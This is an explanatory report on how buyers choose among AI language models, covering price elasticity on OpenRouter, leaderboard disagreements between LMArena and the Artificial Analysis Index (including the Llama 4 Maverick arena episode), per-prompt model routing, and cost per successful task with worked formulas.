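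Nagle and Yue argue that their estimate is conservative in one respect, because OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than others to try open models. They describe the saving as the value buyers implicitly place on things that prices and benchmarks don't measure. On that reading, the $24.8 billion includes both money buyers waste and money they spend on real advantages, in unknown proportions.

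### Why the estimates of price elasticity differ

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price. If buyers choose mainly by price, elasticity should be strongly negative. The three studies produced very different estimates.

| Source | Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | All models, with no allowance for quality | −0.05 to −0.07 |
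| Nagle and Yue | Different models, allowing for openness and usually for scores | −0.58 to −1.09 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model, day by day | −1.11 |

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use against its price and found a nearly flat line. A model that cost 10% less was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. But expensive models are often better, which attracts buyers despite the higher price. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about five times as much per token as a version of DeepSeek V3 and was used about twice as much. A small Qwen model cost only 5 cents per million tokens but had roughly one nine-thousandth of Claude's use.

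A little algebra shows how a flat line can hide a strong response to price. Suppose that

log(use) = −ε × log(price) + q

where ε is the size of buyers' response to price and q stands for everything else they value in a model. If q rises by δ for every unit of log(price), a line through all the models has a slope of −ε + δ. With ε at 1.11 and δ at 1.05, the slope is −0.06, which is about what Aubakirova and colleagues found. The line alone therefore can't support their conclusion that demand responds little to price.

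Demirer and colleagues removed most of the difference in quality by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model. Their regression accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in the model's overall popularity, so it tests whether a host processes fewer tokens on days when it becomes more expensive relative to its competitors. In 32,539 daily observations, a 1% higher price was associated with about 1.1% fewer tokens.

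Switching hosts is much easier than the switch in Nagle and Yue's puzzle, because the developer gets the same model from either host. OpenRouter's software favours cheaper hosts by default, so it can also make the switch automatically. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may therefore partly reflect an algorithm rather than developers' choices. They called the estimate preliminary, and the abstract of the journal version doesn't mention it.

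Nagle and Yue's range comes closest of the three to measuring how buyers choose between models, and it suggests that price matters quite a lot when models are otherwise similar. But their figures are correlations. A popular brand could raise both a model's price and its use, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

### Speed between hosts

The regression by Demirer and colleagues also includes latency, here the seconds until the first token, and throughput, the tokens per second after that. The elasticity for latency was −0.13, so a host with twice the latency would process about 9% fewer tokens, compared with about 54% fewer for a host with twice the price. Hosts had plenty of room to compete on speed, since in 14% of observations latency was more than five times that of the fastest host for the same model.

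The estimate for throughput was −0.07, which was not statistically significant. Faster output should attract buyers, so a positive estimate would have made more sense. Demirer and colleagues point out that hosts have limited capacity and slow down when they receive more requests. Extra demand probably also lengthens the wait for the first token, in which case the true effect of latency is larger than the estimate.

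These results show that buyers, or OpenRouter's software on their behalf, favour faster hosts. But every comparison is between copies of the same model, so the results don't show whether a developer would accept a less capable model to save time, which is the choice the retailer faces with its support agent.

### Who stays with a model

Another way to study choice is to see how long developers keep using a model. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users into cohorts by the month they started, and counted the share who were active in later months. Most cohorts shrank quickly, but a few early ones lasted longer. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month. Later cohorts kept a much smaller share of their users. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash never had a cohort that lasted.

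Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Cinderella glass slipper" effect. They propose that some developers have a problem no model can solve until a new one happens to fit it. Those developers then build their systems around that model and have little reason to leave. Some cohorts of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again, perhaps because people had tried other models and returned.

However, the first users of a new model may differ from later ones. Professional developers who follow every release could have steadier work for a model than people who try it months later out of curiosity. The records don't include the text of requests, so Aubakirova and colleagues could not check whether the users who stayed had solved a new problem. Even in the best cohorts, about 60% of users were no longer active by the fifth month.

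Demirer and colleagues studied which models developers used less when a new one came out. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as usage of the new model grew. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost little. If developers chose from the whole market by score, these competitors should have lost more usage to a better Claude.

### Tokens and spending in late 2026

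OpenRouter's usage has grown since these studies. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that weekly usage rose from 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Over the same period, agents' share of tokens rose from 19% to 79%. An agent may re-read its own work dozens of times during one task, so much of this growth could come from longer tasks rather than more tasks.

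Chinese models now lead OpenRouter in tokens processed. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53% (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week*, 2026). In mid-September, the Chinese figure was 61 trillion of 127 trillion, or 48% (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 20th Straight Week*, 2026). Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly tokens in the year to November 2025.

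The Chinese share differs from the open-weight share because some Chinese companies also sell closed models and some American ones release open weights. Most of the leading Chinese models are probably open, so open-weight models probably now process around half of the tokens or more. That would be a large change from 2025, when every study found that they processed less than half.

One model accounts for much of the Chinese lead. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 65 trillion tokens in that November week, almost a third of the total. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put it at 77.8 trillion in the week to 7 December, after it fell 28%, or about 30 trillion. By comparison, the three American models in November's top nine processed 19 trillion between them.

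Models rank differently by spending. OpenRouter's customers spend more on coding than on any other type of task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accounts for 22% of that coding spending, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is second with 10.1%, according to OpenRouter figures cited in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), a German-language report on the Chinese state news site China.org.cn.

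A model that costs a tenth as much per token as another must process ten times as many tokens to bring in the same money. Cheaper models therefore tend to have a larger share of tokens than of spending, and neither share may reflect the value of the finished work. The new figures also don't show that developers moved existing work from closed models to open ones. Agents have created a great deal of new demand, and the three American models processed 30% more tokens than in the previous week, even though they trailed far behind.

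### American companies and Chinese open-weight models

Some of the largest users of open-weight models would not appear in these figures, because they run the models themselves. A joint report of 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes three American companies that use Chinese models: the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen attribute adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and conclude that no American open-weight model can compete at the price and performance buyers want.

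Airbnb's case resembles that of the retailer with a support agent. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the report, says that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the models' developers, so spending on model makers can greatly understate how much companies use open models.

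The committees chose companies that had already adopted Chinese models, so the report can't show how common the practice is. The chairmen also want to restrict it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions. But the companies' reasons for adopting the models are useful evidence, because lawmakers who oppose the practice have little motive to exaggerate its benefits.

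### Possible reasons for paying more

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons buyers passed over cheaper open models in 2025 and say their data can't distinguish between them. The other evidence makes some reasons more plausible than others.

The difficulty of switching models can only be part of the explanation. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, and the Berkeley teams had similar trouble with upgrades. Yet many developers on OpenRouter change models often. The ten most used models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of the tokens, although none of them existed in February. Moving between two versions of Claude may be easier than moving to another company's model, because prompts written for one version are more likely to work with the next. This would help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet took so few tokens from competitors.

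Data rules and trust probably matter more to a bank than to a maker of phone apps. A company can keep its data away from a Chinese developer by running the model on American servers, as Airbnb does. Nagle and Yue nonetheless met organisations that feared foreign interception even when they hosted the models themselves. Other concerns are better founded. A small host may offer less legal recourse than a large supplier, and the House chairmen argue that ordinary evaluations can miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

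Some buyers may not have noticed the better offers. Nagle and Yue found that buyers could have made part of the saving without open models, because newer closed models were also cheaper and better than some popular older ones. Distrust of open models can't explain why a developer ignores a better closed one, but the work of switching might.

The remaining possibility is that closed models are better in ways the benchmarks don't measure. Programming provides the best evidence for this, because code is easy to check and developers depend less on a brand's reputation. Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, at prices well above those of open models. Many developers also kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet was released with better scores at nearly the same price. Demirer and colleagues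 take this as a sign of differences that public benchmarks don't measure, though some of those developers may just have delayed upgrading.

Scores and price therefore predicted choice poorly in 2025, as the choice test requires, but this could be because of missing measures, habit or both. Of the measures on the retailer's list, the three studies analyse only token prices and, when comparing hosts, latency. To find out whether buyers of closed models were paying for fewer wrong answers or steadier results, researchers would have to add measures of both to the same regressions.

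## When leaderboards disagree: Llama 4 in 2025 and Muse Wonder in 2026

Buyers who shortlist models by score can get different shortlists from different leaderboards. In November 2026, Meta's model Muse Wonder was fourth on the best-known ranking by human votes, three places above Claude Fable 5.2. But it scored 21 points below Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

### Ratings from human votes

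The ranking by votes comes from LMArena, which began as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor to the site types a prompt, two models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It gives each model i a single rating, R_i, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings:

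P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

LMArena's software computes the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model rated 100 points above another wins 64% of the time.

The differences near the top are small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, gives the ratings for 16 to 22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Muse Wonder had 1511. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and its older Claude Opus 4.6 both had 1503. By the formula, voters would prefer Muse Wonder to Fable 5.2 about 51% of the time. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 29th place with 1482 points, would beat the leader 44% of the time.

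A vote records which answer a person liked. It doesn't account for price, and the voter may not notice an invented fact. The overall rating also covers whatever visitors ask, so it can hide differences between types of work. For example, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for the previous week ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro 24th overall but 12th on a separate board for building web pages and other user interfaces.

### Averages of benchmark scores

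Artificial Analysis runs benchmarks itself and combines the results in a weighted average:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

Here s is a model's score on a benchmark, and w is that benchmark's weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) set the following weights for version 5 of the Index, launched on 27 October.

| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many source files | 15% |
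| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning about long documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agent tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
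| HLE-Diamond | Very hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

The weights reflect Artificial Analysis's judgement of what matters, and few buyers would choose the same ones. Counting physics twice as much as business workflows makes little sense for the retailer with a support agent. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 retired tests, including two that simulate customer service, as the retailer's agent provides: τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking.

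Artificial Analysis replaces tests partly because models become too capable for them. In September 2026, it dropped the science test GPQA Diamond for this reason and gave more weight to tests with hidden questions, which are harder for laboratories to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By version 5, tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the Index.

These changes can greatly affect how models compare. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. Scores also depend on the effort setting. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort. The low-effort score is below Muse Wonder's best score.

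### Llama 4 Maverick

Both methods depend on customers getting the same model that was ranked on the leaderboard, which did not happen with Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. Meta announced an LMArena rating of 1417, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It described the rated model as an experimental chat version, but the version developers could download was different.

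The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers with many emoji. LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could read the answers, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it entered in 32nd place.

The votes were probably sound, since people did prefer the experimental version's answers. The mistake was to treat them as evidence about another product. The case also shows how much a laboratory can raise a rating by tuning a model for voters. LMArena can correct for part of this by including the length and formatting of answers in the Bradley-Terry calculation, which gives a model less credit for wins due to style. It has since made this adjustment the default.

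### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena's reply

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena's rules had favoured a few large companies. They analysed about two million contests among 243 models. LMArena let companies test unreleased models anonymously and decide which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

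Testing many variants can raise a company's best score in two ways. First, every rating contains some random error, so the highest of 27 ratings is likely to be too high. If all 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the highest rating would be too high by about two standard errors. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the size of the error by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings 17 points apart. Second, the variants may really differ, and testing them lets the company find the one that voters like best.

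Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. They found that training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from arena prompts.

LMArena disputed several of the figures and the conclusion. It replied that any company could submit more variants, so one that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so a gain there does not translate directly into a gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit private variants and stop companies from withdrawing scores. LMArena rejected the idea of publishing scores for unreleased models, because nobody outside the company could check them. But it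 promised to mark some scores as provisional until new votes came in after release.

As new votes accumulate, they reduce the random error in a rating, but they don't correct for selection. If a company chose a variant because voters like its manner, that variant will keep its high rating however many people vote, and the retailer's customers may want something quite different from a support agent.

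### What Meta and Artificial Analysis measured

Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claimed "state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks" for a series of two models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave Muse Wonder 44 points on the Index, while Fable 5.2 has 65. Most of the difference between Meta's claim and this score comes from what each company compared.

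Most of Meta's first places came from Full. Park (2026) checked the announcement against Meta's model card and developer documents in *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시*, a post on a Korean forum for AI developers. Only subscribers who pay $50 a month or more for Meta's coding tool can use Full. Developers who build their own products through Meta's programming interface get the ordinary Muse Wonder, which scored the 44 points, and setting its effort to maximum does not turn it into Full.

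The tests differed as well. Nine of the 14 rows in Meta's table cover agents, four cover coding and one is the Artificial Analysis Index. A Muse model came first in seven rows and Claude Opus 5.5 in six. The ordinary Muse Wonder beat all three rivals in only four. Some of Meta's strongest results need qualification. MemoryBench is Meta's own test of long-term memory. On SWE-Marathon, which tests long software projects, Meta reported 57.5% for Full, but Park found 53.1% on the official leaderboard, less than two points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

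Meta's table compared its models with Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. It included no Google model, and Fable 5.2 did not yet exist. In that table, Full scored 56 on the version of the Index then in use, and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Two weeks later, Opus 5.5 also scored 58 on version 5 of the Index. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places on that version, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. If Full has a complete score on version 5, it must therefore be 50 or lower. The gap between Full and Opus 5.5 would then have grown from two points to at least eight, most likely because of the new tests.

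Meta's claim can therefore be true of Full on some agent benchmarks even though the ordinary model scores far below Fable 5.2 on a broad average. A smaller conflict remains on AutomationBench-AA, an agent benchmark of business workflows, where the ordinary Muse Wonder is not state of the art. Artificial Analysis gave it 68.1%, about ten points less than Gemini 4 Argon. Meta's Muse Ember got the same score, at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per Index task. On this evidence, a company that wants a model for such workflows has little reason to buy Muse Wonder.

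As with Maverick, developers could not build on the version with the best results. But Meta was more open this time, giving the two models different names and listing them separately in its table, and subscribers can at least use Full.

Meta also tried to answer the suspicion that laboratories train for popular benchmarks. It plotted its models' scores on tasks like those it had trained for against their scores on tasks it had not targeted. Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for an earlier Meta model would predict. This is useful evidence that the training carried over to other work, although Meta chose both sets of tasks and compared Full only with its own older model.

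### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Muse Wonder could be an unusual case. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), is a simple way to measure the agreement between two whole rankings. For each pair of models, one checks whether both leaderboards put the same model ahead. With C pairs in agreement, D pairs in disagreement and n models,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they order half of the pairs the same way.

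Five current models have published results on both boards, and the effort settings match wherever both boards state one. The arena rankings are for 16 to 22 November. The Index scores are from version 5, which Artificial Analysis published from 27 October onwards, so the dates match only roughly.

| Model | Place on the arena | Index score | Order on the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd | 50 | 2 |
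| Muse Wonder | 4th | 44 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th | 65 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 29th | 46 | 3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 30th | 32 | 5 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Five models make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs.
2. The boards disagree on three pairs. The arena puts Argon and Muse Wonder above Fable 5.2, and Muse Wonder above Kimi K3.1 Pro, while the Index has the opposite order each time.
3. They agree on the other seven pairs.
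4. So τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4.

This is moderate agreement, but five models are too few to establish much. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 29 agree with the arena's order at least as well as the Index does, so two unrelated rankings would produce a τ of 0.4 or more about 24% of the time. Some pairs are also very close on the arena, and reversing a single pair changes τ by 0.2.

Opus 5.5 could be added to the comparison as a sixth model, although the arena tested it at high effort and the Index at maximum. IT之家 reported a score of 1507 points for the week of 9 to 15 November, between Muse Wonder and Fable 5.2. With Opus 5.5 included, the two leaderboards rank nine pairs of models in the same order and six in the opposite order, and τ falls to 0.2.

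The result shows that a buyer who took the top model of these five would choose Argon from one board and Fable 5.2 from the other, but not which choice is better. Kendall's τ also ignores the size of each gap, so Muse Wonder's eight-point lead on the arena, equivalent to 51 wins in 100, counts as much as its 21-point deficit on the Index. The disagreement also doesn't meet the ranking test for systematic divergence, because both boards rank models by headline scores rather than by something like cost or error rate.

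### Which model wins on which prompt

Two models with the same average can be good at different things. Suppose model A answers 90% of the retailer's refund questions correctly and 60% of its delivery questions, while model B does the reverse. If both kinds of question are equally common, each model averages 75%. A system that sends refund questions to A and delivery questions to B gets 90% right.

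Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured how large this effect could be for 21 models on 16 benchmarks. Most of them work at Martian, a company that sells software for directing prompts to different models. They ran every model ten times on every prompt and compared two quantities. The usual leaderboard method finds the model with the best average over all prompts. Their alternative takes the best model for each prompt separately and then averages:

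(1/N) × Σₙ maxₗ μₙₗ

Here N is the number of prompts and μₙₗ is the chance that model l answers prompt n correctly. On MedCalcBench, which tests medical calculations, the best single model got 70.5% right, and choosing the best model for each prompt raised the score to 86.4%. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent benchmark, where the score rose from 40.8% to 49.0%.

Luck can distort this calculation, as it can with LMArena's private variants, because the model with the highest score on a prompt may only have been lucky in its ten attempts. Fowler and colleagues found that this error could inflate accuracy estimates by up to 8.7% and used statistical models to remove it.

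They report that choosing the best model for each prompt cuts errors by 54% on average. That figure is the mean of 16 percentages, so a benchmark with hardly any errors left counts as much as a hard one. For example, the score on the Python version of the coding test HumanEval-X rose only from 97.4% to 99.5%, but this cut errors by 80%. The average error rate across all the benchmarks fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of about 36%.

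The paper's subtitle gives a still larger gain of 82%, but to reach it a buyer would need to generate several answers and have a perfect judge pick the right one at no cost. Even the smaller gain requires knowing in advance which model will succeed. Real software has to guess from the prompt, so both gains are upper limits. Still, they show that a model in second or third place often succeeds where the leader fails. Version 5 of the Index has the same pattern on a larger scale, with six different models leading its nine benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Terminal-Bench 4.0, although it was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 overall when Version 5 came out.

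Common ranking methods may also favour models that are never the best at anything. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) studied 27 models that make predictions from tables of data. They added an imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset, and it reached first place on Elo and on average rank. Another imaginary model, which came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest, missed the top ten on four of five measures. These weren't language models, but the calculation works the same way for any list of competitors. Such rankings might suit a buyer who wants one dependable model for everything, but a buyer with one narrow task could miss the best model for it.

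### When a score cannot settle a decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give a formal condition for when a benchmark is enough to decide what to deploy. Let E(m) be the evidence a buyer has about model m, such as its Index score, and let D(m) be the right decision, such as "use it" or "reject it". The evidence is complete for that decision if there is a rule φ such that

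D(m) = φ(E(m)) for every model m.

For a score to be enough to make a decision, the same decision must be right for any two models with the same score. A single pair that breaks this condition proves that the score is not enough.

Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 both score 36 on the Index at maximum effort, but Artificial Analysis put their costs per task at $0.14 and $0.41. A retailer that can spend at most 20 cents on a task of this kind should consider Muse Ember and reject Haiku, but it couldn't work that out from the Index score alone. A retailer that can spend 50 cents could afford either model, and cost may not be enough to decide between them because Haiku's hallucination rate is twice Muse Ember's.

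Further calculation with the same scores therefore can't help the buyer, who has to measure something new. A ranking, a percentile or a finer average of the Index adds no information to the original results.

Mansouri and Arai tested how often benchmarks fail the condition, mostly with data from chemistry and materials science. In one test, the evidence was seven laboratory results for each chemical compound, and the decision depended on an eighth result, a sign of toxicity. They grouped compounds with identical results on the first seven, and 97.9% of the groups contained compounds that differed on the eighth. Yet following the majority in each group led to the wrong decision for only 1.19% of compounds. In a test on materials, the same approach was wrong 20.3% of the time. An incomplete benchmark can therefore be nearly harmless or quite misleading, and the formal condition doesn't distinguish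 between the two.

In both tests, measuring the missing property wherever the evidence was unclear almost eliminated the errors, but the researchers had to measure about 97.5% of the materials and over 99% of the compounds. They calculated that the extra work would be worthwhile only if one measurement cost less than about 21% of the cost of a wrong decision for the materials, and less than about 1.2% for the compounds. The retailer faces a similar calculation before it runs a trial. Testing three or four shortlisted models on a few hundred old conversations costs little compared with months of badly handled refunds, but testing every model with an Index score would probably waste money.

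## Cost per finished task: OpenAI's 2026 scorecard and independent tests

When the retailer tries its shortlisted models on old conversations, it learns what each run costs and how often each model succeeds. A price list gives only the price per token, and the model with cheaper tokens can cost more to use.

### Why the price of a token misleads

Companies that sell access to a model charge for each run by the token:

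run cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

*Efficient Agents* (2025), a paper on reducing the cost of agents, calculates the cost of an attempt this way. A buyer can look up both prices in advance but has to run the task to find out how many tokens the model uses.

In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and both scored 53 points on the Intelligence Index. Yet the average Index task cost $7.63 with Fable 5.1 and $3.26 with Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 produced about 78,000 output tokens per task and Astra about 27,000. The extra 51,000 tokens account for $2.55 of the $4.37 difference. Most of the rest is probably the cost of input tokens, because an agent sends its earlier work back to the model at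 every step.

A high token price can also make a model look more expensive than it is. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but a coding task cost only about 15% more, because Astra used a third as many tokens.

Even a price cut may not lower the cost of a task. Anthropic's 75% cut in the price of re-reading text saved about $1.40 per Index task with Fable 5.1. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at maximum effort, the new model produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, so the cost per task still rose by 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76. Anthropic's claim of a much lower cost per task is about coding benchmarks, so both results can be true. At the next lower effort setting, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per Index task, less than Fable 5 at maximum effort.

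Buyers also pay for failed attempts. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can prove that software written in the programming language Rust is correct. Claude Opus 4.5 had 1.67 times the input price of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cost 2.4 times as much per task. Its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. One Opus 4.5 attempt cost more than $500, and the model stopped without proving the main property.

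### The cost of a success

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others. Someone checks every result, catches every failure and runs the model again until it succeeds. The chance that the first success comes on attempt n is (1 − p)^(n−1) × p, and the average number of attempts is 1/p. If each run costs r and each check costs h, then

cost per successful task = (r + h) / p

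*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes the same ratio of cost to success rate as a general measure for language models, and allows users to add the cost of checking. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per success, free checking | $0.17 | $0.44 |
| Cost per success, $0.50 per check | $1.00 | $1.00 |
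| Cost per success, $2 per check | $3.50 | $2.67 |

If checking is free, A is much cheaper despite its failures. But someone has to check every run, and A needs 1.67 runs per success while B needs 1.11. At $2 per check, checking costs $3.33 per success for A and $2.22 for B, a gap larger than the difference in token costs.

Setting the two costs equal gives the price of checking at which the models break even:

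h = (p_A × r_B − p_B × r_A) / (p_B − p_A) = (0.6 × 0.40 − 0.9 × 0.10) / 0.3 = $0.50

At $60 an hour, 30 seconds of staff time costs 50 cents. If checking an answer takes longer than 30 seconds, the retailer should choose B.

### Missed failures and useless retries

Programmers can often catch failures almost for free by running tests, but a support agent's wrong answer may go unnoticed until a customer complains. Suppose the retailer checks nothing, and each wrong answer costs it d in undeserved refunds and repeat calls. The cost per successful task is then (r + (1 − p) × d) / p. Setting the two models' costs equal gives the same equation as before, so they still break even at d = $0.50. If a wrong answer costs the retailer more than that, B is cheaper per successful task even without checks.

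Retries may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. Model A might handle every simple refund correctly and fail on every order that arrived in several parcels. Running it again on those orders would only waste money. If a person takes over each failed task at a cost of e, the average cost of finishing a task is

r + h + (1 − p) × e

Checking now costs the same for both models, so it doesn't affect the comparison. B is cheaper when e is more than (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.60) = $1, or one minute of staff time at $60 an hour. The retailer needs to know how its agent fails, as well as how often, to tell which formula applies.

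### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI recommended this kind of measure to its customers in July 2026. OpenAI's *How to manage AI investments in the agentic era* (2026) advises companies to track "cost per accepted outcome", counting repeated attempts, the use of tools and human review. Three days later, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published the scorecard, which has four questions:

1. Is the AI finishing useful work?
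2. What is the full price of a success?
3. How dependable are the results?
4. As a company uses AI more, does it get more for its money?

For the second question, OpenAI uses cost per successful task, as the retailer's list does, with employees' time and rework included. A company can calculate this from its own records without assuming that retries are independent. For the third question, the company can count how many results were ready to use, needed correction or needed a person to take over. From these counts, the retailer could tell whether its failures need a few seconds of editing or a whole conversation with a member of staff.

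Friar calls the overall measure "useful intelligence per dollar", but gives no formula that combines the four answers. The scorecard also gives figures for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released the week before. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% and Claude Fable 5 scored 69.9%, and OpenAI estimated that Sol's token bill was 36.2% lower than Fable 5's. On that estimate, Sol cost about 39% less per solved task (each model's bill divided by its success rate). On a set of coding tests from Artificial Analysis, Sol had the best score and used 54% fewer output tokens than "another leading model".

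These figures are much closer to what buyers need than a score alone, but they leave out the cost of checking the work, which only the customer can estimate. OpenAI therefore recommends the full measure but reports only the part it can calculate from token use.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to promote the measure. According to Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value*, executives were sending everyday tasks to the cheapest model that could do them and keeping frontier models for the hardest work. OpenAI's models are among the most expensive, so it benefits when customers judge models by cost per result rather than price per token. That interest doesn't make the formula wrong, and OpenAI advises customers to use smaller models that meet their standard. But the formula favours an expensive model only when that model fails less often and failures are costly enough.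 If most tasks are as routine as Wharton and Accenture estimate, a cheap model may rarely fail on them.

### An outside check on GPT-5.6

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) largely supports OpenAI's claims. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 on the Index, one point below Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. On the coding tests, it scored higher than Fable 5 at about 40% lower cost, close to the saving OpenAI estimated for DeepSWE. The check isn't fully independent because Artificial Analysis tested the models for OpenAI before their release.

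The results are less favourable to Terra, the GPT-5.6 model between Sol and the cheaper Luna. OpenAI presents Terra as a balance between performance and cost. But for every effort setting of Terra, Artificial Analysis found a setting of Sol or Luna that scored higher in its tests for no more money, or scored the same for less. Terra could still be a good choice for a particular company's work, but only a trial would show that.

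### Cost on the Artificial Analysis Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June 2026 as a standard figure for every model it tests. It divided the total cost of running the Index by the number of tasks, including the ones the model got wrong. The figure therefore corresponds to r in the formula, and a buyer still needs a success rate to calculate the cost per finished task. The Index score can't serve as that rate because it averages tests with different scoring methods.

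Several pairs of models had similar scores but very different costs in 2026. The July figures for AA-Briefcase, the test of office projects, come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the November comparison comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Test | More expensive model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Index, June | Claude Opus 4.8: 56 points, $1.78 per task | GPT-5.5: 55 points, $0.99 |
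| Index, July | Claude Fable 5: 60 points, about $3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 points, $1.04 |
| AA-Briefcase, July | Claude Fable 5: 1574 Elo, $22.30 | Claude Opus 5: 1720 Elo, $17.79 |
| Index, September | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 points, $7.63 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 points, $3.26 |
| Index, November | GPT-6 Astra: 57 points | GPT-6.2 Sol: 57 points at about 15% of Astra's cost |

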